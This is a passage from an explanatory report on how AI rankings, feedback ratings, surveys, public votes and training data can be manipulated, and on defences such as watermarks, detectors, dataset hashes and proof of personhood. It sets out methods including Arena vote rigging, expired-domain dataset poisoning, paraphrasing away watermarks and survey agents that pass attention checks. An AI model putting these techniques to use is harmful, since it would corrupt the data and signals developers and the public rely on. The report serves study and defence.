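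However, the site picks models at random, so the attacker would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to meet that fifth-ranked model often enough. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that wastes fewer prompts. Each model's score depends on all the others, so a vote between two other models can improve the target model's rank, for instance by lowering the score of the model just above it. A simulated attacker who voted in every comparison could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

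Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already blocked suspected bots, limited how quickly people could vote and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It then worked with Huang and colleagues on further measures, including logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. In January 2025, it said it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. The researchers estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, mostly for training the classifier. If the site refused repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost about $2.20 and the attack on first place roughly $450,000, which would strongly deter a hobbyist but perhaps not a company with billions in revenue.

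Some defenses would make the published ranking less accurate. A site can flag accounts whose votes differ from other users' votes, but an attacker can avoid this by following the published ranking in every comparison that doesn't involve the favored model. Huang and colleagues showed that publishing slightly inaccurate scores would expose such an attacker, because the attacker's votes would copy the errors. The inaccurate scores would also mislead everyone else who consults the leaderboard.

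New models are probably the easiest to promote with false votes because they have the fewest real ones. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents, 250 false wins raise its win rate to 60 percent. This adds about 70 points to its rating on the site's scale (400 × log₁₀(1.5)). The same 250 votes would barely change the rating of a model with 50,000 votes.

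### Honest votes on chosen questions

Manipulating a leaderboard may not require false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several attacks on about 100,000 past votes. In one, people asked only questions that suited a favored model and then voted honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place after the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. Checks for dishonest voting would not detect this attack, because every voter preferred the answer they chose. Similarly, an opinion poll can mislead through its choice of questions even if every answer is sincere.

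In another attack, a company entered extra copies of a model that usually lost to the company's own model but beat its rivals. This raised the company's model by up to 15 places. Politicians in Kiribati have used a similar trick. Some elections there use the Borda count, which gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them, so a party can gain by nominating extra candidates. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same weakness. Nauru gives much less weight to low rankings, and the trick seems far less effective there. When Fleisig and colleagues applied Nauru's idea to the leaderboard, the largest gain from extra copies fell from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose very slightly.

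Combining chosen questions with extra copies lifted one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models moved more than ten places. The researchers did not test this on the live site. They found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Gains of two or three places took less than 2 percent of the votes in their data. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2 percent is more than 100,000 votes.

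Companies can also raise their leaderboard rankings without manipulating votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists private testing and selective disclosure among the practices that can distort rankings. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about 10 points. The highest-scoring version will on average appear 15 points better than it is. Arena allows companies to test several versions before release, but it marks the top scorer's result as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of this advantage.

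### Fake accounts inside AI products

The experiments don't show whether anyone could run large numbers of false accounts on a commercial AI service without the company stopping them at once, but Anthropic reported such a case in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) says that Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts it called fraudulent. Anthropic attributed the accounts to operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

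Anthropic says the operators used the accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own Qwen models, a practice known as distillation. The case is evidence that fake accounts operate at scale inside AI products, but not that anyone has tried to change Claude through feedback such as ratings.

If these accounts had rated answers as often as the software developers did, at 0.6 percent of turns, they would have left about 900,000 ratings. But they averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, which made them easy to notice. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 200 ratings were enough to change a small model's multiple-choice answers, and one account could leave that many over a few months without standing out. A company that detects distillation by its volume could therefore miss an attack on its ratings.

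Anthropic also accused two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of passing their own customers' conversations through Claude. Those customers were real people, but they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's chatbot. Even genuine questions can therefore mislead a developer that studies its logs to learn what its users want, when the questions come through accounts that hide who is asking.

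### Paid raters who use AI

Developers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting, instructing and paying raters themselves, but a paid rater can pass the work to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. In a later study, about 30 percent of workers used one when the instructions didn't mention AI. Asking workers not to use it, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

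These percentages may not apply to rating, because the workers were writing text and the first study was small. But a rater choosing between two answers only clicks once, which leaves an investigator even less to examine than a written summary does.

Such raters may mean no harm, but their errors are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers, and 300 of them ask the same AI model, which always makes the same choice. If those 300 count as one rater with a weight of 300, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 + 300²), or about 11. This is the extreme case, because AI models vary their answers and some workers will overrule them. Still, the developer thinks it has measured what 1,000 people want, when nearly a third of the result reflects one model's preferences. If the model came from the same developer, training on these ratings would also reinforce the model's existing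 preferences.

### AI agents as survey respondents

Survey companies have the same problem, and a greater risk of deliberate fraud, because many online panels pay for each completed questionnaire. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income, education and political outlook. In his 2025 *PNAS* paper, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, he reported that the agent passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots.

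Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a two-point lead is 32 respondents, so adding 33 to the other side reverses it. Reversing a 20-point lead in the same poll would take more than 320.

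Westwood tested his own agent and did not count agents in real panels, so his results show that agents can distort online surveys, not that they have distorted published polls. Panel companies can look for clues outside the questionnaire, such as several members who share a payment account. However, a good record on attention checks is no longer evidence that a respondent is human, and a perfect record is, if anything, slightly suspicious, because people get bored and miss some checks.

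Recruiting survey participants from random home addresses limits the damage each dishonest person can do, though it costs more and takes longer than using an open online panel. Many commercial panels let anyone apply, so one operator can try to enroll fifty invented people. Pew Research Center draws its panel from random home addresses, so an operator can't volunteer. A genuine member could still let an AI agent answer for them, but that would falsify only one set of answers.

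### Asking the public how AI should behave

Some AI developers have gone beyond ratings and asked the public to help write the rules for their models. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior. The best-known experiment so far is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave, and they could add statements of their own.

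Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow. During training, an AI system used these principles to compare pairs of answers, doing much of the work otherwise done by human raters. A principle that reaches the constitution can affect a very large number of comparisons, whereas a single false rating affects only one. This makes the vote an attractive target, even though few people take part in it.

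Each statement received about 34 votes on average. If those votes were evenly split, nine false participants, equal to less than 1 percent of the people taking part, could raise support to 60 percent. Participants could also vote on as many statements as they liked, so a few agents that kept voting could have influenced far more statements than the typical person did.

The organizers used software called Polis, which, instead of simply counting votes, sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike and favors statements that every group supports. A simple version of its measure multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. If 80 percent of each of two groups agree with a statement, the statement scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Under this rule, false participants in one group can't earn a statement a high score if the other group opposes it.

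Agents can block a principle more easily. If agents make up a third of one group and all vote no, agreement in that group falls from 80 to 53 percent and the score drops to 0.43. With enough agents voting alike, the software might treat them as a separate group, and the rule meant to protect minorities from being outvoted would then require their support for every principle.

There is no sign that AI agents took part in 2023, when a convincing one would have been much harder to build and the resulting model was an experiment. Organizers of a similar exercise today would have to assume that some agents will try to join, especially if the result governs a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. They could instead invite a few hundred randomly chosen people to meet in person, as citizens' assemblies do. This would keep out almost all false participants, but such a small group would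 give a less precise picture of what the public wants.

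## Tracing where text and datasets come from

The organizers of a citizens' assembly know who took part, but an analyst who counts comments, or a developer who trains a model on them, starts with finished text and has to trace it back to its source. Provenance is a record of where a piece of content or a dataset came from and how it was changed. A good record shows who published something, when, and whether anyone altered it afterward. It doesn't show whether the content is true or whether a hundred authors are independent. If the opponent of the bus lane signs comments from nine accounts with nine different keys, all nine signatures are valid even though one person controls the accounts.

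### Signed records and plain text

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a camera or editing program that follows the standard saves a picture, it also writes a manifest, a short list of statements about which device or program made the file and what edits followed. The camera or program computes a hash of the picture (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), puts it in the manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Other software can later recompute the hash, check the signature and look up the signer. The "trust model" in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification determines whose signatures count. A manifest can also carry a time-stamp, which C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* describes as "proof of existence" at a given time.

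The system exposes anyone who edits a signed picture and leaves the old manifest attached, but it does nothing about someone who removes the manifest. Taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can also remove it by accident, so a missing record isn't evidence of deception. Signed records help honest publishers prove that an article is theirs, but an operator who doesn't want to be recognized can leave them out. Dishonest publishers can also sign their articles, and the International Burke Institute could have put valid signatures on all 34 of the articles it copied.

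Plain text is harder still, because a comment box has no place for a manifest. C2PA's solution uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally tell a computer which version of a symbol to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write a manifest invisibly after the visible text. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, that this use of the selectors breaks Unicode's rules. According to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible. A 3,000-byte manifest would add 3,000 invisible characters to a comment with perhaps 220 visible ones, and any site that strips unusual characters would delete the manifest.

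A better option for web pages is the C2PA method for HTML, listed in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, which puts the manifest in the page's code. But programs that extract plain text from web pages for pretraining would usually remove the signature.

### Watermarks in AI-written text

A watermark avoids this problem by being part of the wording. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally it picks one of them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that, with a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which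 Google DeepMind published in 2024.

Watermarks are harder to detect in shorter text, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key randomly labels every possible next word 0 or 1, and that on average 50 percent of the words in ordinary text are labeled 1, compared with 60 percent in watermarked text. A detector that flags 200-word texts with at least 117 words labeled 1 will wrongly flag about 1 percent of ordinary texts and catch about 69 percent of watermarked ones. For 50-word comments, the equivalent threshold is 34, and the detector catches only 16 percent of watermarked comments. An analyst who has the account names can recover much of the loss by pooling comments from the same account. Twenty 50-word comments contain 1,000 words, enough to make detection almost certain.

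Editing weakens a watermark more than one might expect, because each word choice depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words and somebody replaces a quarter of all words at random, only 24 percent (0.75⁵) of the words remain intact along with the four before them. OpenAI's own tests show a similarly steep drop. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80 percent of unedited 200-token passages, with a target of 1 percent false alarms.

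*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported far worse results. Its detector recognized only 20 percent of SynthID texts and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of human-written ones. After paraphrasing, it no longer detected the watermark in 58 of the 59 texts it had caught. The study used one configuration from an open toolkit, which may perform worse than the systems Google and Anthropic run. It also cites a 2025 test in which the detector caught 50 percent of texts after paraphrasing and 23 percent after translation. Estimates of how well watermarks work on unaltered text therefore vary widely, but rewording the text made the watermarks much less reliable in all these tests.

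Only someone with access to the key can look for the mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar groups. A volunteer who moderates a forum would have trouble qualifying. No single detector covers every company's text, so a negative result from Anthropic's doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text.

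A positive result means that Claude probably took part in writing or editing the text. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. The watermark contains nothing about the user, so a positive result on nine comments doesn't show whether one operator ordered them all or nine people each asked Claude for help. An operator who runs a downloaded model, as in the agent-run campaigns of 2026, can switch off any watermarking in the software that generates the text.

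### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, and to offer a way of detecting the marks. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law kept that date for new systems but gave those already on the market until December 2, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The law firm Cobalt reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27. Both new and existing systems are now covered. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

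A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the part for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list. DeepSeek, whose model IntelEye used for its fake accounts, had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that their marks are adequate. Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together.

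The code exempts short texts, the kind that matter most for comment counts. According to Freshfields' summary in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies need not watermark passages shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The drafters discussed this threshold with major providers, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged about a quarter of the threshold. The exemption is technically reasonable, since watermarks in such short texts are hard to detect anyway. But it means that the watermarking duty covers the French advertising agency's articles much better than the posts of the 250 accounts that commented on them.

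In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines that extend the marking duty to AI agents when they produce text, images, audio or video for people. The duty does not cover web requests or browser actions, which presumably include an agent's click on an upvote or thumbs-up button. The guidelines also say marking focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects privacy but rules out using the marks to link accounts.

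Companies have interpreted the duty differently. Anthropic applies watermarks worldwide and has added them to many older models, though the mark may be unreliable on some of these if a customer changes how randomly the model chooses words. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, but that business customers who use its models through their own software would have to opt in (Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). An operator posting from outside Europe can therefore get unmarked text from a company that complies. California's marking law covers images, video and audio but not text, as the think tank CEPA points out.

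### Detectors that work without a key

Most analysts have to rely on detectors that look for the style of AI writing instead of a planted signal. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 comments are automated, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of human comments. It catches 450 automated comments, misses 50 and wrongly flags 95 human ones, so about one flagged comment in six is human. If only 0.5 percent of the comments were automated, the same detector would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 100, so most of the comments it flagged would be human.

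The outcome depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 20,100 web pages saved before AI writing was common. Pangram 4, a commercial product, flagged two pages, while a free open model flagged 1,593. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and neither detector made a mistake. However, 200 human texts are too few to establish a false-positive rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors on 200 of them. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 comments, assuming in each case that the detector catches 450 of the 500 automated ones.

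| Wrongly flagged share of human text | Where the rate comes from | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Pangram 4 on old web pages | 1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | Worked example | 95 | 83% |
| 1.5% | Upper limit after no errors in 200 texts | 142 | 76% |
| 7.9% | Open model on old web pages | 753 | 37% |

The best detectors thus do much better than the worked example, at least on web pages. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which used 9,687 human documents, found that general-purpose models from leading companies now match specialized detectors and almost never label human writing as AI-generated. False positives rose on newer text, however, possibly because people have begun to write more like the chatbots they use.

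Comments are harder to classify than these documents because they are short, and many detectors reject very short texts or classify them poorly. Operators can also reword comments to avoid detection. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) found that GPTZero recognized 94 percent of texts written by a DeepSeek model, 82 percent after an ordinary paraphrase, and 52 percent after a tool rewrote them to sound human. The test used only 49 texts, and detectors have changed since. If the detector in the worked example caught only 52 percent, it would miss 240 of the 500 automated comments instead of 50. Detection rates also depend on language. Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of AI texts in languages other than English, and the open model caught 36 percent.

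Detectors also differ in what they count as AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles, GPTZero classified 108 as human that an earlier version of Pangram had labeled as AI-written. The label often depends on how a detector treats human writing that a model has edited. Some benchmarks count a text as AI prose after a model has changed 2 percent of its words, whereas Pangram ignores such light edits. Analysts can also add false positives by defining AI text too loosely. In tests reported in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero seldom flagged human essays as "AI", but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence labels.

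AI detectors can make more errors on some people's writing than on others'. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that GPTZero's scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, with correlations of about 0.3, even in texts from 2013 to 2015, which can't have been written with a chatbot.

A biased detector can distort a count more than the fake comments did. Suppose the 9,500 human comments about the bus lane split evenly and all 500 automated ones oppose it, so that opposition appears to be 52.5 percent. Removing every comment flagged by the detector from the worked example lowers that to 50.3 percent if the 95 human comments it wrongly flags are split equally between the two sides, and to 50.8 percent if all 95 come from supporters. But if the open model's 753 mistakes were all comments from supporters, perhaps because they write more formally,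 opposition would appear to be 54.6 percent. An analyst can therefore use an accurate detector to correct a total even when its results are too uncertain to justify banning a particular person, but it may be better to leave the total uncorrected if the detector is inaccurate.

### File fingerprints and dated archives

The same hashes that protect a signed photograph can show whether a dataset has changed since somebody selected it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed why this check was necessary. Several large image datasets of the time contained only web addresses and captions, so each developer had to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to host different pictures. Developers who downloaded the dataset later would then get those pictures instead of the ones its makers had chosen.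 The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in a widely used dataset for 60 dollars.

The remedy is to publish a hash beside each address, so that developers can discard any file that no longer matches. Several dataset makers did so after the researchers warned them. However, a hash also changes when a website recompresses an image, so developers end up discarding some harmless data. The method fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, so the two should be stored in different places.

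Large open text datasets are less exposed to this trick, because collections such as FineWeb and Dolma 3 distribute the text itself instead of a list of links. Common Crawl's monthly archives also date each saved page, so an investigator can look up what a page contained when the crawler visited, even if its owner has since deleted it. Such archives made it possible to find Chinese state media and the Pravda network's articles in training data.

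But a hash protects only against changes made after the data is selected. If someone vandalizes a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled snapshot, the vandalized version goes into the official copy with a correct hash. A planted blog comment also gets a correct hash if it is on the page when the crawler arrives. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshots in an unpredictable order or holding back recent edits until somebody can check them. Such a delay wouldn't help with comments on an abandoned blog, where there may be nobody left to check them.

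In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom included many of these ideas in official guidance, *AI Data Security*. It tells organizations to verify hashes when they obtain data, sign approved versions, and log later changes in a record that nobody can alter undetected. It specifically discusses expired domains and maliciously timed Wikipedia edits. The guidance isn't binding, and it is easier to apply to a company's own records than to a trillion words from the web.

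Unlike a fixed dataset, the web pages a chatbot retrieves can change. The site's operator may replace the text a day after the chatbot cites it. Someone who follows the link then sees a page that doesn't support the answer and may conclude that the chatbot made the answer up. To show where an answer came from, auditors have to save the page at the same moment as the answer.

### Dataset audits and output tracing

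A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents, so developers also need documentation, and much of it has been poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and traced them to their original sources. Popular hosting sites listed no license for over 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licenses they did list were wrong. The audit covered copyright and credit, so it didn't look for planted text. Still, if a dataset has been passed along so many times that nobody recorded its license correctly, accurate records of who wrote or rated its contents are unlikely to exist either.

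Researchers can also start from a model's answer and search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of the institute's Olmo training data in seconds and finds long passages that appear word for word in an answer. This would work well for a copied slogan or a phrase typical of state media, but badly for an opinion that planted comments each worded differently and the model then paraphrased. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, since the same words may appear in thousands of others.

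Influence methods address cause more directly by estimating how much more or less likely an answer would have become if the model had given a particular training document slightly more weight. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) applied one to an 8-billion-parameter model. The documents with the most influence on a factual answer often didn't state the fact, and a keyword search was better at finding those that did. An investigator looking for planted text needs both methods, because keyword search finds candidate documents and influence estimates suggest whether they affected the model's answers. Only retraining the model without those documents could confirm the effect.

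Both kinds of tracing require the training data, and influence methods also require the model's weights. Outsiders have the data and weights for a few open models. They have neither for the leading commercial models, so they depend on what the developer chooses or is required to publish.

### What the EU's training summaries disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the EU has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Developers use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to list the large public datasets they used, the names and collection periods of their crawlers, and the top 10 percent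 of web domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively but found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. According to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 by early December. AIAL also listed 46 further models that it believed should have a summary, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this list preliminary, and a developer may argue that a summary for one model also covers related models.

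AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The contrast between small open projects and the leading companies is stark.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
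| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

AIAL graded the summaries on its own reading of the law, with particular attention to what copyright holders need, so the grades don't directly measure whether a summary would expose manipulation. The omissions behind the grades are more informative. In August, when AIAL had found 39 summaries, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which version (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). The summaries also used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did something or only reserves the right to. The EU's AI Office is now investigating compliance.

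Developers have some legitimate reasons not to list all their data sources. A full list would help competitors and show an operator which sites are worth planting text on. The second concern is weaker for Common Crawl, whose contents anyone can already inspect. The high grades for Pleias and Apertus show that a developer can disclose much more, though both rely largely on openly available data and so have less to lose by describing it.

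Even a summary that followed the template exactly would reveal only some kinds of planted text. The Pravda network published about 20,000 articles per site in 2024, so some of its sites might well appear among the top 10 percent. Scripted Chinese news would be harder to spot, because a list of domains wouldn't show which unofficial sites had copied it. For planted comments, the list would name the blog where they appeared, but not who wrote them or how many accounts were used.

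Most summaries don't state which version of Common Crawl the developer used. If they did, a researcher could download the same archive, search it for pages from a suspect network and count them. The count would be only an upper limit on how many of those pages the model was trained on, because the developer's filters would remove some. To learn how much of the suspect text remained, the researcher would need the filtered dataset or a developer willing to search it on request. The EU template doesn't require developers to release the dataset or run such searches.

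## Checking that participants are people and limiting each one's weight

A record of a comment's origin doesn't show how many people wrote the comments around it. An analyst can instead limit how much each participant adds to the count. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, 15 automated accounts could have raised one side's share of the comments from 50 to 60 percent. If the analyst counts each account only once, the same formula applies, with accounts in place of comments.

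| What the analyst counts | Genuine total | Fake accounts needed for 60% | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 5,819 | 15 | 1,455 comments |
| Members who posted | 331 | 83 | 83 comments |
| All members | 520 | 130 | 130 votes |

Under equal weighting, the operator needs five to nine times as many accounts but far less text. Counting all 520 members also requires finding out what the silent ones think, for instance by holding a vote.

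Needing extra accounts deters an operator only if accounts are hard to get. At a dollar each, the bill rises from 15 dollars to at most 130. Most sites already allow only one like per account on each post, but operators still fake likes. Requiring an email address or phone number slows operators down, but neither is scarce. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between 4.8 million and 128.1 million dollars in 2022.

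### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing who. Adler and colleagues describe a digital credential that would do this. Some of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind the largest existing system. They don't endorse any particular system in the paper.

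A person first enrolls with an issuer, such as a government office or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't already received a credential from it. This check needs some link to the physical world, because software can't appear in person. The link can be a scan of the body or a passport, which its holder had to get through an in-person process. In a typical design, the applicant's phone then creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs a scrambled version of it without seeing the number itself.

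When the holder later joins a forum, the phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to compute a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the forum that a recognized issuer signed the number behind the pseudonym and reveals nothing else. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym at the same forum, so the forum can detect when someone signs up twice or returns after a ban. The credential produces a different pseudonym at another site, and the two sites can't match the pseudonyms even if they and the issuer pool their records.

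Proof of personhood limits how many accounts a person can have, but not necessarily to one. Each issuer gives a person only one credential. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part, so a person could hold several credentials. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have five accounts, and the forum can't tell that they belong to the same person. The operator who needs 83 accounts then needs only 17 people, or six if the forum also allows three accounts per credential, which the paper mentions as an option.

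### The systems in use

The largest system is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its spherical device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*). The counter on the website of World's developer, Tools for Humanity, shows 18,038,855.

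In January 2026, World had nearly 40 million app users but had verified just over 17 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*. Those 17 million are about 0.2 percent of the world's population. Other systems were far smaller when last counted. Proof of Humanity, for example, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. The government of British Columbia issues a similar credential.

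World's newer uses mostly let one person confirm that another is human. On October 18, 2026, it made its check available to Zoom's business customers. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the video call, then puts a "Human" badge on the participant's picture. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. A forum could use the same kind of check before counting votes, but requiring a World ID today would turn away nearly all its users.

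### Exclusion, surveillance and rented credentials

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential built on passports would exclude them. Adler and colleagues reply that different issuers can accept different evidence, and that sites can make credentials optional, for example by labeling verified accounts. Optional credentials let unverified people keep participating, but to protect the count, the analyst still has to ignore or discount unverified accounts, which biases the result if their owners hold different views from verified users.

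People raise privacy objections both to how a credential is used and to how people enroll. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that an authoritarian government in control of the Orbs could track and profile people across borders. Separate pseudonyms make this harder once people have enrolled, and World says it keeps the signed Orb image on the user's own phone. But neither measure addresses the objection that the company shouldn't scan people at all. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive." In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there, finding that the project had induced people to consent by offering them its cryptocurrency. The Philippines issued a similar order that October.

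A credential can also discourage people who don't trust the mathematics behind it. Someone who criticizes a government under a pseudonym has to believe that nobody can trace the pseudonym to them, and few people can check a zero-knowledge proof for themselves. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. An analyst who counted only verified accounts would then overestimate public support for the government.

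People can also sell their credentials, rent them out or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues expect that if a site doesn't limit how many accounts a credential can open, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. Limits on each credential, expiry dates and repeated checks make a bought credential less useful, though each extra check inconveniences honest users.

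Even an imperfect proof-of-personhood system can make manipulation much more expensive, though it protects large counts better than small ones. If a credential rents for 20 dollars, the 1.05 million added comments needed to turn an even split into a 60 percent majority in the net neutrality case would cost 21 million dollars. At the 50 cents per comment that the industry campaign paid, they would cost about half a million. In the Reddit example, 83 credentials would cost only 1,660 dollars, which many political campaigns could afford.

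None of this stops a corrupt issuer from creating credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers, so that users can leave one they no longer trust. But a site's count remains vulnerable as long as the site accepts the corrupt issuer's credentials.

### Verified people who let an agent post

A real person can enroll honestly and then let an AI agent post for them. World now encourages a version of this. In March 2026 it introduced AgentKit, which lets agents operate on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*.

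If the analyst gives each person one vote, using an agent doesn't give anyone extra weight. An agent can even help people take part if they have little time or write poorly in the forum's language. But it may express opinions its owner has never considered. If many members tell the same model to "take part in local discussions for me", most of the opinions the forum receives may come from the model, even though every member is a real person.

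Adler and colleagues suggest that sites either require disclosure or ban delegation, then look for signs such as round-the-clock account activity. An agent that posts twice an evening would not show that sign. A site could instead ask members to confirm their positions personally before a vote closes, but a determined member could delegate that step too.

### Caps on contributions

A forum can also restrict how much each account posts, as Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* recommends.

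A cap can't protect a count better than counting each account once. If the cap is *c* comments per account, the 331 members who posted can write at most 331*c*. To move an even split to 60 percent, the operator has to add a quarter of the genuine total. Each fake account can supply *c* comments, so 83 accounts are always enough. With a looser cap, many members stay below it, so the operator needs fewer accounts. At 100 comments each, the operator again needs about 15.

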